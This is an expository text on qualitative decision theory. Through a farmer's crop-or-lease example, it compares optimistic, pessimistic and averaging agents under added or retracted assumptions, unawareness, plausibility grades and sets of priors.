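A similar pattern appears as an axiom in the possibilistic theories mentioned earlier, where the agent grades worlds by plausibility. *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (2013) suggests that the labels "pessimistic" and "optimistic" for two of these systems refer to opposite versions of one axiom. The pessimistic version ranks a more informative description of the situation at least as high as a less informative one, and the optimistic version reverses the order. A pessimist could therefore pick the more informative description without calculating anything. The paper describes this as odd, since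 people rarely choose something merely because it is more informative. But a pessimist needn't value information for its own sake to rank the more informative description at least as high, because that description excludes some outcomes and can't introduce a worse one.

An assumption's effect on how good an agent's prospects look is not a reason to believe it. If agents could choose assumptions to make their prospects look better, a pessimist would assume as much as possible and an optimist would assume nothing.

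### Why averagers can't expect to be disappointed

When an averager adds a statement, she drops the worlds it excludes and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. This can raise or lower an option's expected utility. With equal weights, the expected utility of rice is 14/3. It rises to 7 if she learns that the year won't be dry, and falls to 0 if she learns that it will be.

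Before she hears the answer, she gives "not dry" a probability of 2/3. The average of the two later values is 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 0 = 14/3, which is exactly what rice is worth to her now. The general rule is

E(a, T) = p(A) × E(a, T + A) + p(not A) × E(a, T + not A).

E(a, T + A) is the sum of p(w) × u(a, w) over the worlds where A is true, divided by p(A). Multiplying by p(A) removes the division, and adding the matching sum for the worlds where A is false gives the total over all worlds, which is E(a, T). This applies to an option she has already chosen. If she can learn whether A is true before choosing, the average may be higher, which is why averagers will sometimes pay for information.

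An optimist's values don't balance in this way, because her value for rice before the answer equals her value after the more welcome answer. The world where rice does best must be compatible with one of the two answers, so that answer leaves rice's best-case value at 10, and the other can only leave it unchanged or lower it. A pessimist's value beforehand equals her value after the less welcome answer.

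### Three additions to the farmer's theory

The next table shows what each farmer does after adding one statement to the original theory, with her value for the chosen option in brackets. The averager starts with equal weights.

| Added statement | Optimist | Pessimist | Averager |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rice (10) | Lease (4) | Wheat (5) |
| Not dry | Rice (10) | Wheat (5) | Rice (7) |
| Not wet | Wheat (7) | Lease (4) | Wheat (5) |
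| Not normal | Rice (10) | Lease (4) | Rice (5) |

Adding the assumption "not dry" removes the year in which both crops do worst. The worst case for wheat rises from 3 to 5, which is better than the lease, so the pessimist switches from the lease to wheat. The averager switches to rice, which now averages 7, while wheat averages 6. The optimist's choice stays the same because neither crop does best in a dry year.

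The assumption "not wet" rules out the year that made rice attractive to the optimist. The pessimist keeps the lease because a dry year is still possible, and wheat would pay only 3 in it. The averager keeps wheat, which still averages 5, while the average for rice falls to 2.

Adding the assumption "not normal" changes only the averager's choice. Normal years were the main reason to plant wheat. Without them, wheat averages 4 and rice averages 5. The optimist's value for wheat also falls, from 7 to 5, but she wasn't going to plant wheat anyway.

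An assumption can therefore change an extreme agent's choice only if it removes every world in which some option takes its extreme value. Even then, the choice may stay the same, as it does when the optimist assumes "not normal".

The optimist and the pessimist also change their minds for different reasons. Adding an assumption can't raise any option's best-case value, so if the optimist's chosen option keeps its value, it is still at least as good as the others. She switches only if that value falls. The pessimist's chosen option can't lose value when she adds an assumption, so she switches only if the worst-case value of another option rises. In the table, the optimist gave up rice after an assumption ruled out the wet year, whereas the lease was worth 4 to the pessimist both before and after she gave it up.

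### How to value "A or B"

Weakening a theory from A to "A or B" adds the worlds compatible with B to those compatible with A. For a fixed option, the optimist's value under "A or B" is the higher of the optimist's values under A and under B, and the pessimist's value is the lower of the pessimist's two values.

The averager's value for "A or B" lies between her values for A and B when the two are incompatible, meaning that no world makes both true. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory around this idea in *The Logic of Decision*. He gave each proposition a "desirability", which measures how good it would be to learn that it is true. Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that the desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and B, weighted by how probable each is if one of them is true. If the farmer has planted rice and thinks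 a wet year three times as likely as a dry one, "wet or dry" is worth 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 0 = 7.5 to her.

Gravel, Marchant and Sen (2016), in *Conditional Expected Utility Criteria for Decision Making under Ignorance or Objective Ambiguity*, compare adding possibilities to adding a student to a class, which raises the class average exactly when the new student's grade is above it. Their averaging axiom says that adding a separate set B of possibilities to a set A is an improvement if and only if B is better than A. Extreme agents, who judge by the best or the worst possibility, violate this axiom. For example, an optimist who has planted rice considers a dry year worse than a wet one, but adding the possibility of a dry year to that of a wet one makes no difference to her.

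In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker uses a similar condition, which requires "A or B" to rank strictly between A and B whenever the agent prefers A to B. He points out that this condition alone doesn't make the agent an expected utility maximiser. The agent's preferences can determine a probability and a utility in the usual way only if they also satisfy a further condition, which he calls impartiality.

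Gravel and colleagues introduce a condition, balancedness, which shows how an averager's preferences between theories reveal her probabilities. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is worse than either, and no two of them can be true together. If she would rather learn "A or C" than "B or C", she must think A more probable than B, because A does more to offset the bad possibility. Balancedness requires this test to give the same answer whichever C she uses, since otherwise the test would make no sense. The test reveals nothing about an extreme agent's probabilities, because an optimist values both "A or C" and "B or C" as much as A, and a pessimist values both as much as C.

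These rules for "A or B" apply to a single option. When the agent still has to choose between options, a disjunction can be worth less than either part, because the agent must choose without knowing which part is true. In the earlier bet on a coin, where a correct call pays 10 and declining pays 4, "the coin will land heads" and "the coin will land tails" are each worth 10 to every agent. "Heads or tails" is still worth 10 to an optimist, but only 5 to an averager with equal weights and 4 to a pessimist, who declines.

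### If she would do it either way

Savage gave the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. He concludes that he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage called the principle behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle.

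Optimists and pessimists both reason like the businessman. If wheat has a higher worst case than rice given A, and also given B, then the lower of wheat's two worst cases is higher than the lower of rice's. The same argument works for best cases. An averager reasons this way too when A and B are incompatible, because wheat has the higher average given each, and the two averages then combine with the same weights for both crops.

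The Hurwicz rule doesn't follow the principle, as Brafman and Tennenholtz show. In a variant of the farmer's problem, rice pays 10 in a wet year, 9 in a normal year and 0 in a dry year, while the neighbour offers to lease the field for 8 in a normal year and 4 otherwise. The farmer gives the best and the worst case equal weight. She plants rice if she knows that the year will be normal (9 against 8), and also if she knows that it will be wet or dry (5 against 4). If she knows neither, rice is still worth 5, but the lease is worth (4 + 8)/2 = 6, so she leases.

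Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, argue that the principle is not a law of logic and can fail, although almost everyone accepts it immediately. They connect it with causality and with Simpson's paradox, in which one treatment does better than another in each of two groups of patients but worse in the groups combined. This can happen when the mix of patients differs between the treatments. The same problem can arise in a decision when an option changes how likely each world is. The farmer doesn't face it, because the weather doesn't depend on what she plants.

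### The Swiss chocolate example

The two election results can't both happen, so their sets of worlds don't overlap. Brafman and Tennenholtz study a stronger requirement, closure under unions, which also applies to sets that do overlap. If an agent prefers one action to another given each of two sets of worlds, it must also prefer that action given their union.

Closure under unions seems obvious in some cases and less so in others. An assistant that brings coffee when it knows the temperature is cold or mild, and also when it knows it is mild or hot, should presumably bring coffee when all three are possible. Brafman and Tennenholtz also describe Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes every other kind. He finds an unmarked bar, which he would eat if he knew only that it was either Swiss or American, and also if he knew only that it was either Swiss or French. If his choices are closed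 under unions, he must also eat it when it could be Swiss, French or American. If he would take the risk with any single alternative to Swiss, he must eat the bar even when it could come from any of six countries, only one of which is Switzerland.

Suppose eating Swiss chocolate is worth +3 to Alex, eating any other chocolate −2 and leaving the bar alone 0. If he gives each possible country the same probability, eating the bar is worth:

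- Swiss or American: (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5
- Swiss or French: (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5
- Swiss, French or American: (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.33
- any of six countries: (3 − 5 × 2)/6 = −1.17

As an averager, he eats the bar in the first two cases and leaves it in the other two. The Swiss possibility supports eating in both smaller sets, but it counts only once when they are combined. An averager with these utilities eats the bar only if he gives Swiss a probability above 2/5. An optimist eats it as long as Swiss is possible, because 3 is more than 0. A pessimist with these utilities also obeys the requirement, because he leaves the bar in all four cases.

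Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that closure under unions amounts to two separate requirements, closure under unions of sets that don't overlap and state-splitting invariance, which Milnor calls column duplication. Alex's case shows that an averager with equal weights meets the first requirement but fails the second. If there were two identical Swiss worlds, one paired with the American world and one with the French, the sets would no longer overlap. Eating would average 0.5 over all four worlds, so he would eat the bar. Merging the Swiss worlds would then lower the average to −0.33. The Hurwicz rule meets only the second requirement, while the rules that judge solely by the best world or solely by the worst meet both.

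*Towards a Unified Belief Structure in Games with indeterminate probabilities* (2013) states a generalised sure-thing principle: if an agent would make the same decision in every information situation, it should also make that decision without knowing which situation it is in. The wording leaves open whether these situations can overlap. An averager can accept the principle if overlap is ruled out, but if overlap is allowed, the principle implies that Alex should eat the bar.

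If an agent has two possible actions and finitely many possible worlds, and is never indifferent between the actions, closure under unions is also enough for an observer to find values with which maximin reproduces its choices. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, give the example of someone who wears a sweater when she knows it is cold and when she knows only that it is cold or mild, but in no other state of information. To find suitable values, the observer looks at pairs of worlds that call for different actions. She wears the sweater when it could be cold or mild, so going without one in the cold must be worse for her than wearing one in mild weather. She leaves it off when it could be cold or hot, so wearing one in the heat must be worse than going without one in the cold. The observer can assign 0 to wearing a sweater in the heat, 1 to going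 without one in the cold, 2 to wearing one in mild weather, and 3 to every correct choice. Maximin then gives the right action in all seven possible states of information.

This person leaves the sweater off when any weather is possible but puts it on after learning that it won't be hot. "Not hot" rules out the worst case for wearing the sweater, just as "not dry" ruled out the worst case for wheat.

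### When a strict preference becomes a tie

Savage's principle also has a strict part. If the businessman definitely prefers buying given one result, and is not opposed to buying given the other, he should definitely prefer buying when he doesn't know the result. Savage makes an exception for results that the agent considers virtually impossible. The extreme agents violate this strict part.

Rice pays 10 in a wet year, 4 in a normal year and nothing in a dry year, while the lease always pays 4. A pessimist who knows the year will be wet strictly prefers rice, but if she knows only that it won't be dry, she is indifferent, because both options pay 4 at worst. An optimist who knows the year will be dry strictly prefers the lease, but if she knows only that it won't be wet, she is indifferent, because both options pay 4 at best. An averager who gives each remaining kind of year a positive probability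 still strictly prefers rice in the first case and the lease in the second.

When indifference is possible, Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition of closure under unions requires only that a weak preference in both parts carries over to the combined set, and that a strict preference in both parts remains strict. A strict preference in one part and a tie in the other may therefore combine into a tie.

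Savage's formal axiom P2 says that if two options have the same outcomes outside some event, changing those shared outcomes shouldn't change which option the agent prefers. *On rereading Savage* (2021) points out that P2 involves four acts, while the businessman compares only two, and argues that the businessman's story illustrates dominance instead.

The pessimist also violates P2. Suppose one contract pays the farmer 2 in a wet year, another pays 1, and both pay 3 in any other year (numbers adapted from Brafman and Tennenholtz). The pessimist prefers the first contract, because its worst case is 2 and the other's is 1. If both contracts pay 1 instead of 3 in other years, she is indifferent, although their wet-year payments have not changed.

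### Theories too weak to guide a choice

If a theory leaves enough worlds open, every option may have the same best case and the same worst case. Suppose the farmer admits two more possibilities. A developer might buy the field for 10 whatever she has done with it, or a flood might ruin her and the neighbour alike, so that every option pays nothing:

| | Wet | Normal | Dry | Developer | Flood | Best | Worst |
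|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Plant wheat | 5 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Lease the land | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Neither the optimist nor the pessimist can now choose, and mixing the best and worst cases by the Hurwicz rule doesn't help. The averager still can. With equal weights, wheat is worth 5, rice 4.8 and the lease 4.4. The order is the same as before because each new world adds the same amount to every option.

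Which assumption would help depends on the agent. If the pessimist can rule out the flood, she goes back to the lease, but ruling out the developer does nothing for her. The reverse is true for the optimist. Maximin and maximax also take into account worlds in which all the agent's options do equally well, although an agent could ignore them.

Gravel and colleagues criticise "extremist" rules with an example about money. One decision yields either $1 or $1,000,000. The other could yield any whole number of dollars from $0 to $999,999. Both extreme rules favour the first, but Gravel and colleagues think averages give a good case for the second. With equal weights and utility measured in dollars, however, the first has a slightly higher average, $500,000.50 against $499,999.50, so the argument needs someone for whom extra dollars matter less as she gets richer. The argument is much stronger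 under a weaker theory that allows either decision to yield $0 or $1,000,000 as well. The extreme rules then rank the two equally, although the second averages $500,000 and the first only about $333,334.

Ties of this kind are especially common when options either succeed or fail, as in the form-of-address program of Marković and colleagues. If the customer's gender and marital status are both unknown, "Mr", "Ms" and "Mrs" each have a best case of 1 and a worst case of 0. Adding "the customer is a man" makes both the optimist and the pessimist choose "Mr". Adding "the customer is married" lets the optimist rule out "Ms", which fails in every compatible world, but the pessimist still ranks all three equally.

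An agent with a weak theory can also strengthen it by considering only the worlds it finds most plausible. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a version of maximin that does this. They also prove that ordinary maximin can explain every pattern of choice that the new version can, as long as an observer is free to assign a value to each action in each world. The observer only has to add a large enough amount to every value in the less plausible worlds, so that the worst case never falls there. Someone who sees only a farmer's choices couldn't tell whether she ignores floods or takes them into account but considers any result of a flood better than a bad harvest.

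## When does new information widen the set of worlds?

Suppose a forecaster persuades the farmer that the year won't be dry, and she then learns that he made it up. She no longer has a reason to exclude a dry year, so that world returns to her set. The inequalities for added assumptions are now reversed, so no option's best-case value can fall and no option's worst-case value can rise. A pessimistic farmer had planned to plant wheat, which was worth at least 5 without a dry year. She now goes back to the lease, which is worth 4.

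When the set of worlds grows, a pessimist changes her choice only if her chosen option's worst case gets worse, and an optimist only if some other option's best case improves.

### Giving up an assumption

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard theory of belief change, usually called AGM after their initials. In AGM, an agent contracts its beliefs when it gives up a statement without accepting the opposite. It revises them when it accepts a new statement and keeps its beliefs consistent. To revise by A, the agent first gives up "not A" if it believes it, and then adds A. If A doesn't contradict its beliefs, the agent just adds A.

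Logic alone doesn't settle how to contract a theory. Suppose the farmer assumes both "not normal" and "not dry", so she is convinced that the year will be wet. All three agents would then plant rice, which is worth 10. If she comes to doubt that the year will be wet, she has to give up at least one of the two assumptions:

- If she gives up only "not normal", the year could be wet or normal, and the pessimist plants wheat (5).
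- If she gives up only "not dry", the year could be wet or dry, and the pessimist leases (4).
- If she gives up both, the pessimist also leases (4).

The optimist plants rice in every case, because a wet year is still possible.

In the AGM tradition, an agent makes this choice by ranking its beliefs by entrenchment, which is how reluctant it is to give each one up. *Modal Logics for Qualitative Possibility and Beliefs* (2013) connects this ranking with a ranking of worlds by plausibility. A statement is highly entrenched if even the most plausible world in which it is false is hard to believe. If the farmer finds a normal year easier to believe than a dry one, "not dry" is more entrenched, and she should give up "not normal". The paper proves that every plausibility ranking of worlds produces an entrenchment ranking with certain standard properties, and that every ranking with those properties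 comes from some plausibility ranking. An agent that knows which worlds are next in plausibility therefore knows how to contract its theory.

Revision can raise or lower either agent's value. If the farmer has ruled out a dry year and then learns that the year will be dry, the pessimist's value falls from 5 to 4 and the optimist's from 10 to 4. If she was certain of a dry year and learns that it will be wet, both values rise from 4 to 10.

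### Presumptions and surprising facts

An agent can also leave out worlds because it presumes that things will go normally. Boutilier, in *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory*, describes an agent with two rankings of worlds, one by preference and one by normality. The agent first finds the most normal worlds that fit the facts, and only then considers its preferences. Suppose it is cloudy, and clouds usually bring rain. The agent expects rain and takes its umbrella, even though the best cloudy world is one in which no rain falls and the umbrella is at home.

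The farmer could reason in the same way. Suppose her worlds also settle whether her wells are low in spring, and she ranks them like this:

| Plausibility | Worlds |
|---|---|
| Highest | Wet year with full wells; normal year with full wells |
| Middle | Normal year with low wells; dry year with low wells |
| Lowest | Wet year with low wells; dry year with full wells |

Before she hears anything about the wells, she considers only the top row, so she presumes that the year won't be dry. Then a neighbour tells her that the wells are low. This rules out the whole top row, and the most plausible worlds left are the two in the middle row. She now considers a normal year and a dry one:

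| | Optimist | Pessimist | Averager, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Rice (10) | Wheat (5) | Rice (7) |
| After | Wheat (7) | Lease (4) | Wheat (5) |

The farmer has added a fact and retracted none, yet the pessimist's value has fallen from 5 to 4. This can't happen in classical logic. Here, the new fact made her drop the presumption that had ruled out a dry year, so a dry year is possible again. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic.

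An optimist's value can rise for the same reason. If she presumes that the year won't be wet, she considers normal and dry years and values wheat at 7. If she then learns that the river is unusually high, she may consider wet and normal years instead and value rice at 10.

Most facts don't widen the set. If a new fact fits some of the worlds the farmer already considers, those worlds remain the most plausible, so her set only shrinks and the earlier inequalities apply. The set moves to new worlds only when the fact contradicts something she presumed, in this case that the wells would be full.

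The main weakness of this approach is that the decision maker settles what to expect before considering what is at stake. A farmer who regards floods as abnormal ignores them, however ruinous they would be. An averager would weight the harm by its probability. In *Qualitative Decision Theory*, Tan and Pearl (1994) address this problem with a framework in which surprising worlds can count if they are extremely desirable or undesirable.

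### Thinking of a new possibility

The farmer could have described a dry year even while she excluded it. Other worlds are missing from her set because she has never thought of them. Suppose a friend asks what she would do if the tenant didn't pay. The question had not occurred to her, so she adds a normal year in which the tenant defaults:

| | Wet | Normal | Dry | Normal, tenant defaults | Best | Worst |
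|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Plant wheat | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Lease the land | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The pessimist now switches from the lease to wheat, and her value falls from 4 to 3. The optimist still plants rice, but she would switch to wheat if she realised that a film company might pay her 50 for the use of a wheat field in a normal year. That world is also far-fetched, but it gives wheat the highest best-case value.

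Neither agent considers how likely the new world is. The pessimist would give up the lease even if the tenant had paid on time for forty years. The averager from earlier, who gives a dry year 80 per cent and the other two years 10 per cent each, leases because the lease is worth 4 to her and wheat 3.6. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the tenant will default, the lease is still worth 3.996 to her, so unlike the pessimist she keeps it.

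More generally, suppose an option has expected utility E, and the averager adds a world with probability q in which the option has utility u. If she scales down her other probabilities evenly, the option is now worth (1 − q)E + qu, so its value changes by q(u − E). Adding a far-fetched world, where q is small, therefore changes the value little unless u is very far from E. If she instead gives the film company a 1 per cent chance, taken from the 10 per cent for a normal year, wheat is worth 3.6 + 0.01 × (50 − 7) = 4.03, and she too plants wheat.

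### What happens to the old probabilities?

An averager who thinks of a new world has to take its probability from somewhere. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states as

p₁(E) / p₁(F) = p₀(E) / p₀(F),

where p₀ and p₁ are the agent's probabilities before and after it becomes aware of the new possibility, and E and F are any events it could already describe. In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent removes worlds and scales up the probabilities of the others. Here it adds worlds and scales the others down. In both cases the ratios between the worlds that remain stay the same.

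Karni and Vierø distinguish refinement, in which the agent divides up a world it already had, from expansion, in which it adds a world that its old set left out. The difference can affect what the farmer does. Let q be the probability of a default, and consider the averager who expects a dry year:

- **Refinement.** She decides that "normal year" always covered the case of a default. Wheat is still worth 3.6, and the lease is worth 4 − 4q. A normal year has a probability of only 10 per cent, so q can't be higher than 0.1, and the lease never falls below 3.6.
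- **Expansion.** She decides that her old worlds all assumed a tenant who pays. Wheat is now worth 3.6 + 3.4q, because the new world is one in which wheat does well. The lease is again worth 4 − 4q. She switches to wheat if q is above about 0.054.

Reverse Bayesianism doesn't apply unchanged when an agent learns of a new possibility and rules out an old one at the same time. According to *Unforeseen Evidence*, an agent who learns of new worlds satisfies the rule exactly when all the old worlds are still possible. In a generalised version, the probability ratios must stay the same only for events the agent considers possible both before and after the change.

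The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson raise a more basic objection: a new possibility can change the relative likelihood of the old ones. Suppose the wells are low, so the farmer thinks a dry year twice as likely as a normal one. Then someone mentions that the quarry may be pumping out groundwater, which had never occurred to her. If it is, low wells are not much of a sign of a dry year. She should now think a dry year less than twice as likely as a normal one, but reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep the ratio at two to one. This seems to be a genuine counterexample, since she could already describe both kinds of year and hasn't ruled out either. The optimist and the pessimist avoid the problem only because they have no ratios to preserve.

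Another difficulty arises when someone else decides what the decision maker becomes aware of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a principal who offers contracts to an agent whose costs she doesn't know. She may not have thought of every type of agent she could be facing, and the agent can make her aware of more types for its own reasons. If she keeps her old probability ratios, she may take seriously some types that would never have told her. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types she can't rule out after considering the disclosure. It also requires her to be wary, which means giving some probability to at least some of the new types.

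Pessimists are especially easy to manipulate in this way. A miller who wants the farmer to grow wheat only has to mention that tenants sometimes default. To change the averager's mind, he would have to persuade her that a default was reasonably likely.

An agent can also expect to encounter things it hasn't thought of. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models an agent that samples objects one at a time and gives some probability to the next one being of an unknown kind. Under one of the paper's conditions, sampling a known object doesn't change how the agent compares the chance of something new with the chance of a different known object.

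The farmer could try the same approach by adding a world called "something else". An averager would need a probability for that world and an estimate of each option's payoff in it. An optimist or a pessimist needs only the payoffs, but can't limit their influence by giving the world a low probability. If every option could have the worst possible outcome in that world, the pessimist faces the same tie as when she considered a ruinous flood.

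### Can an agent act when it knows its set is incomplete?

This question was central to a debate in 2025 and 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. The debate began with a series of posts by Anthony DiGiovanni about altruists who care equally about all the consequences of their actions, however distant, but are unaware of most of what those actions might lead to. According to the EA Forum's *CFP*, a call for critiques with a prize, he argues that evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse for comparing actions, so estimates of their value should be severely indeterminate and the altruist has no justified verdict on which action does more good. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument and counterarguments to it, considers the reply that some cautious steps, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer,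 might still be justified. It argues that anyone who accepts this reply should take those steps instead of the more popular ones, whose justification depends on arbitrary judgements.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a lack of computing resources. Someone may know all the relevant facts but not have had time to work out what follows from them. West argues that in this model one can estimate and bound how much is missing.

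A bound of this kind would help an averager whose payoffs are limited. With equal weights, the farmer's wheat is worth a third of a point more than her rice. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 10, rice can beat wheat by at most 10 points in any world she has overlooked. She can be sure of her choice as long as the overlooked worlds have a total probability below 1/31, or about 3 per cent. The altruist is in a harder position because nobody knows a comparable limit on how good or bad the distant future could be. The bound doesn't help a pessimist, because she ignores probabilities.

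*The Train to Arbitraryland* raises a different doubt, that it is unclear when a person's understanding becomes too coarse for their best guess to be trustworthy. DiGiovanni accepts some version of this problem, but maintains that our understanding is already too coarse when the aim is to promote the impartial good.

*A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* represents an unaware agent by two probability distributions that it can't weigh against each other. Under the first, action A makes a certain event happen and action B prevents it. Under the second, the effects are reversed. Suppose the agent's choice depends only on these probabilities and not on the order in which the actions are listed. Swapping A and B then gives the same problem, so the agent must choose each with probability one half. The event therefore has a 50 per cent chance under both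 distributions, which is also what a pessimist who wanted it to happen would aim for.

The post then adds a requirement called reflective stability. If an agent can either make a decision in its usual way or hand it over to someone else who would decide differently, it should keep the decision. Two cases show the conflict:

1. The other person would choose A 75 per cent of the time. Keeping the decision gives the event a 50 per cent chance under both distributions. Handing it over gives 75 per cent under the first and 25 per cent under the second. The agent must therefore choose 50 and 50 over 75 and 25.
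2. A fair coin determines whether anyone gets to choose between A and B. If nobody does, the event is certain under the first distribution and impossible under the second. The other person would always choose B. Keeping the decision now gives 75 and 25, while handing it over gives 50 and 50. The agent must therefore choose 75 and 25 over 50 and 50.

No rule that looks only at these probabilities can do both. A pessimist fails in the second case because she would hand over the decision in order to raise the lowest probability from 25 to 50 per cent. Reflective stability might be too strict, since the pessimist could avoid the problem by committing to a plan before the coin lands. The post leaves open whether a better definition of reflective stability would remove the contradiction.

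### Grading worlds by plausibility

*Decision Making for Symbolic Probability* (2012) criticises maximin and similar rules for ignoring uncertainty and focusing on worst-case performance. One remedy that still doesn't require probabilities is to grade the worlds. The optimistic rule of Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, which appeared earlier, has a pessimistic counterpart:

- optimistic value of *a* = the maximum over all worlds w of min(π(w), u(a, w))
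- pessimistic value of *a* = the minimum over all worlds w of max(n(π(w)), u(a, w))

Here π(w) is the plausibility of w, graded on the same scale as the utility u(a, w). For the farmer, this scale runs from 0 to 10. A plausibility of 10 means w is completely plausible, 0 means it is impossible, and at least one world must have a plausibility of 10. The function n reverses the scale, so n(π(w)) is 10 − π(w).

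In the pessimistic formula, a world w cannot lower an option's value below n(π(w)). This limit is 0 for a completely plausible world, which therefore counts in full, and 10 for an impossible world, which therefore has no effect. Sabbadin (2013) describes the two formulas as extensions of maximax and maximin.

Suppose the farmer gives the three original years a plausibility of 10 and the tenant's default a plausibility of 1. For each option and world, the next table shows the higher of n(π(w)) and the utility:

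| | Wet | Normal | Dry | Normal, tenant defaults | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant rice | 10 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Plant wheat | 5 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Lease the land | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The pessimist keeps the lease because the far-fetched default no longer counts against it. The optimistic formula similarly limits the film company's influence, since the lower of 1 and any payment is at most 1.

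For an averager, each increase in the probability of a default lowers the lease's expected utility a little, but in the pessimistic formula a default has no effect on the lease until the default's plausibility exceeds 6. At 7 the lease ties with wheat, and above 7 the pessimist plants wheat.

In *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, Dubois, Prade and Régis Sabbadin illustrate this difference with a lottery whose prize changes from a seaside trip to a less attractive mountain trip. An agent that uses a rule of this family either doesn't mind the change, because it didn't expect to win, or values the ticket as highly as the mountain trip itself. An averager values the new ticket less than both the old ticket and the mountain trip. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin consider their approach suited to one-time decisions, whereas averaging treats a choice as if the agent faced it repeatedly.

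An agent can also use the grades to respond to surprises. Under the rule Sabbadin uses, the agent drops every world that an observation rules out, raises the most plausible of the remaining worlds to the top grade and leaves the others as they were. Suppose the farmer gives the worlds in the three rows of her well table the grades 10, 4 and 1. At first wheat has the highest pessimistic value, 5. When she hears that the wells are low, she raises normal and dry years with low wells from 4 to 10, and the lease becomes best, with a value of 4. She made the same choices when she considered only the most plausible worlds. If she graded the middle row 7 instead of 4, she would lease from the start, because a dry year would be plausible enough to reduce the value of wheat to 3.

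### What the shared scale assumes

Amgoud and Prade (2012), in *Using arguments for making decisions*, apply both formulas to a version of Boutilier's umbrella example. The sky is cloudy, and the agent is certain to degree λ that clouds bring rain. Staying dry has the highest priority, and not having to carry anything has a lower priority σ. The values are:

| | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value |
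|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | n(σ) | n(σ) |
| Leave it at home | n(λ) | 0 |

The pessimist takes the umbrella. The optimist leaves it at home exactly when n(λ) is higher than n(σ), that is, when λ is lower than σ. So she has to compare how certain she is of rain with how much she minds carrying an umbrella. Amgoud and Prade state that they assume certainty and priority share one scale.

Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin explain how such a scale could come from an agent's choices. If the farmer considers a bet that pays 10 in a wet year and 0 otherwise exactly as good as a guaranteed payment of 4, then 4 is the grade for a wet year. This grade measures how plausible a wet year is if she is an optimist, and how certain a wet year is if she is a pessimist, since a pessimist's value for the bet is n of the plausibility that the year won't be wet. This makes the comparison easier to understand,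 but it assumes that she can rank every such bet against every guaranteed outcome. Someone who adopted the graded rules because she had only rough judgements may not be able to do this.

Her choice depends on how she converts plausibility into utility, as well as on how she ranks worlds and outcomes. In *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, Phan Giang and Prakash Shenoy write this conversion as a separate function, h, which turns grades of plausibility into grades of utility and keeps their order. Suppose two pessimistic farmers rank the worlds and outcomes the same way, and both call a default "unlikely". One converts "unlikely" to 2, so the possible default can't lower the lease's value below 8, and she leases. The other converts it to 8, so the lease is worth only 2 to her, and she plants wheat.

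Giang and Shenoy also object to how the formulas treat completely plausible extremes. Suppose a contract could pay 10 or 0, and both outcomes are completely plausible. The pessimistic formula makes it no better than a guaranteed 0, and the optimistic formula makes it as good as a guaranteed 10. They propose valuing each option by a pair of grades, one for the best possible outcome and one for the worst. The contract gets the pair (10, 10), which ranks strictly between a guaranteed 0, with (0, 10), and a guaranteed 10, with (10, 0). Under their rule, outcomes between the extremes still don't affect an option's value when both extremes are completely plausible. If wet and dry years are both completely plausible, rice gets the pair (10, 10) whatever it pays in a normal year.

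## What changes when the agent has a set of probabilities?

An agent can also represent partial knowledge by using several probability distributions at once, instead of grading worlds by plausibility. Suppose the farmer concludes from weather records that half of all years are normal, but can't tell how the other half divides between wet and dry. If q is the probability of a wet year, a dry year has probability 0.5 − q, and q could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Each value of q gives one probability distribution over the three kinds of year, and these distributions together are her set of priors.

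She can now work out the expected utility of each option under every prior:

- rice: 10q + 4 × 0.5 = 2 + 10q, which ranges from 2 to 7
- wheat: 5q + 7 × 0.5 + 3 × (0.5 − q) = 5 + 2q, which ranges from 5 to 6
- lease: 4

A pessimist with a set of priors picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, so she plants wheat. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. An optimist compares the highest expected utilities and plants rice. A farmer who gives weight *x* to the highest and 1 − *x* to the lowest values rice at 2 + 5*x* and wheat at 5 + *x*, so she plants rice if *x* is above 0.75.

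When the pessimist had only a set of worlds, she leased the field and ignored the utility of rice in a normal year. With a set of probabilities, that utility matters to her. If it were 6 instead of 4, the lowest expected utility of rice would rise from 2 to 3. She knows the probability of a normal year, so she cares which outcome goes with it. This violates the permutation condition, so the theorems about extremes no longer apply.

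If she admits every distribution over the three years, she faces her original problem again. An option's expected utility is a weighted average of its utilities in the three years, so it can't be lower than the worst of them, and it equals the worst if that year has probability 1. The lowest expected utility is therefore the worst-case value, and by the same reasoning the highest is the best-case value. If she admits only one distribution, the lowest and highest are equal and she is an averager.

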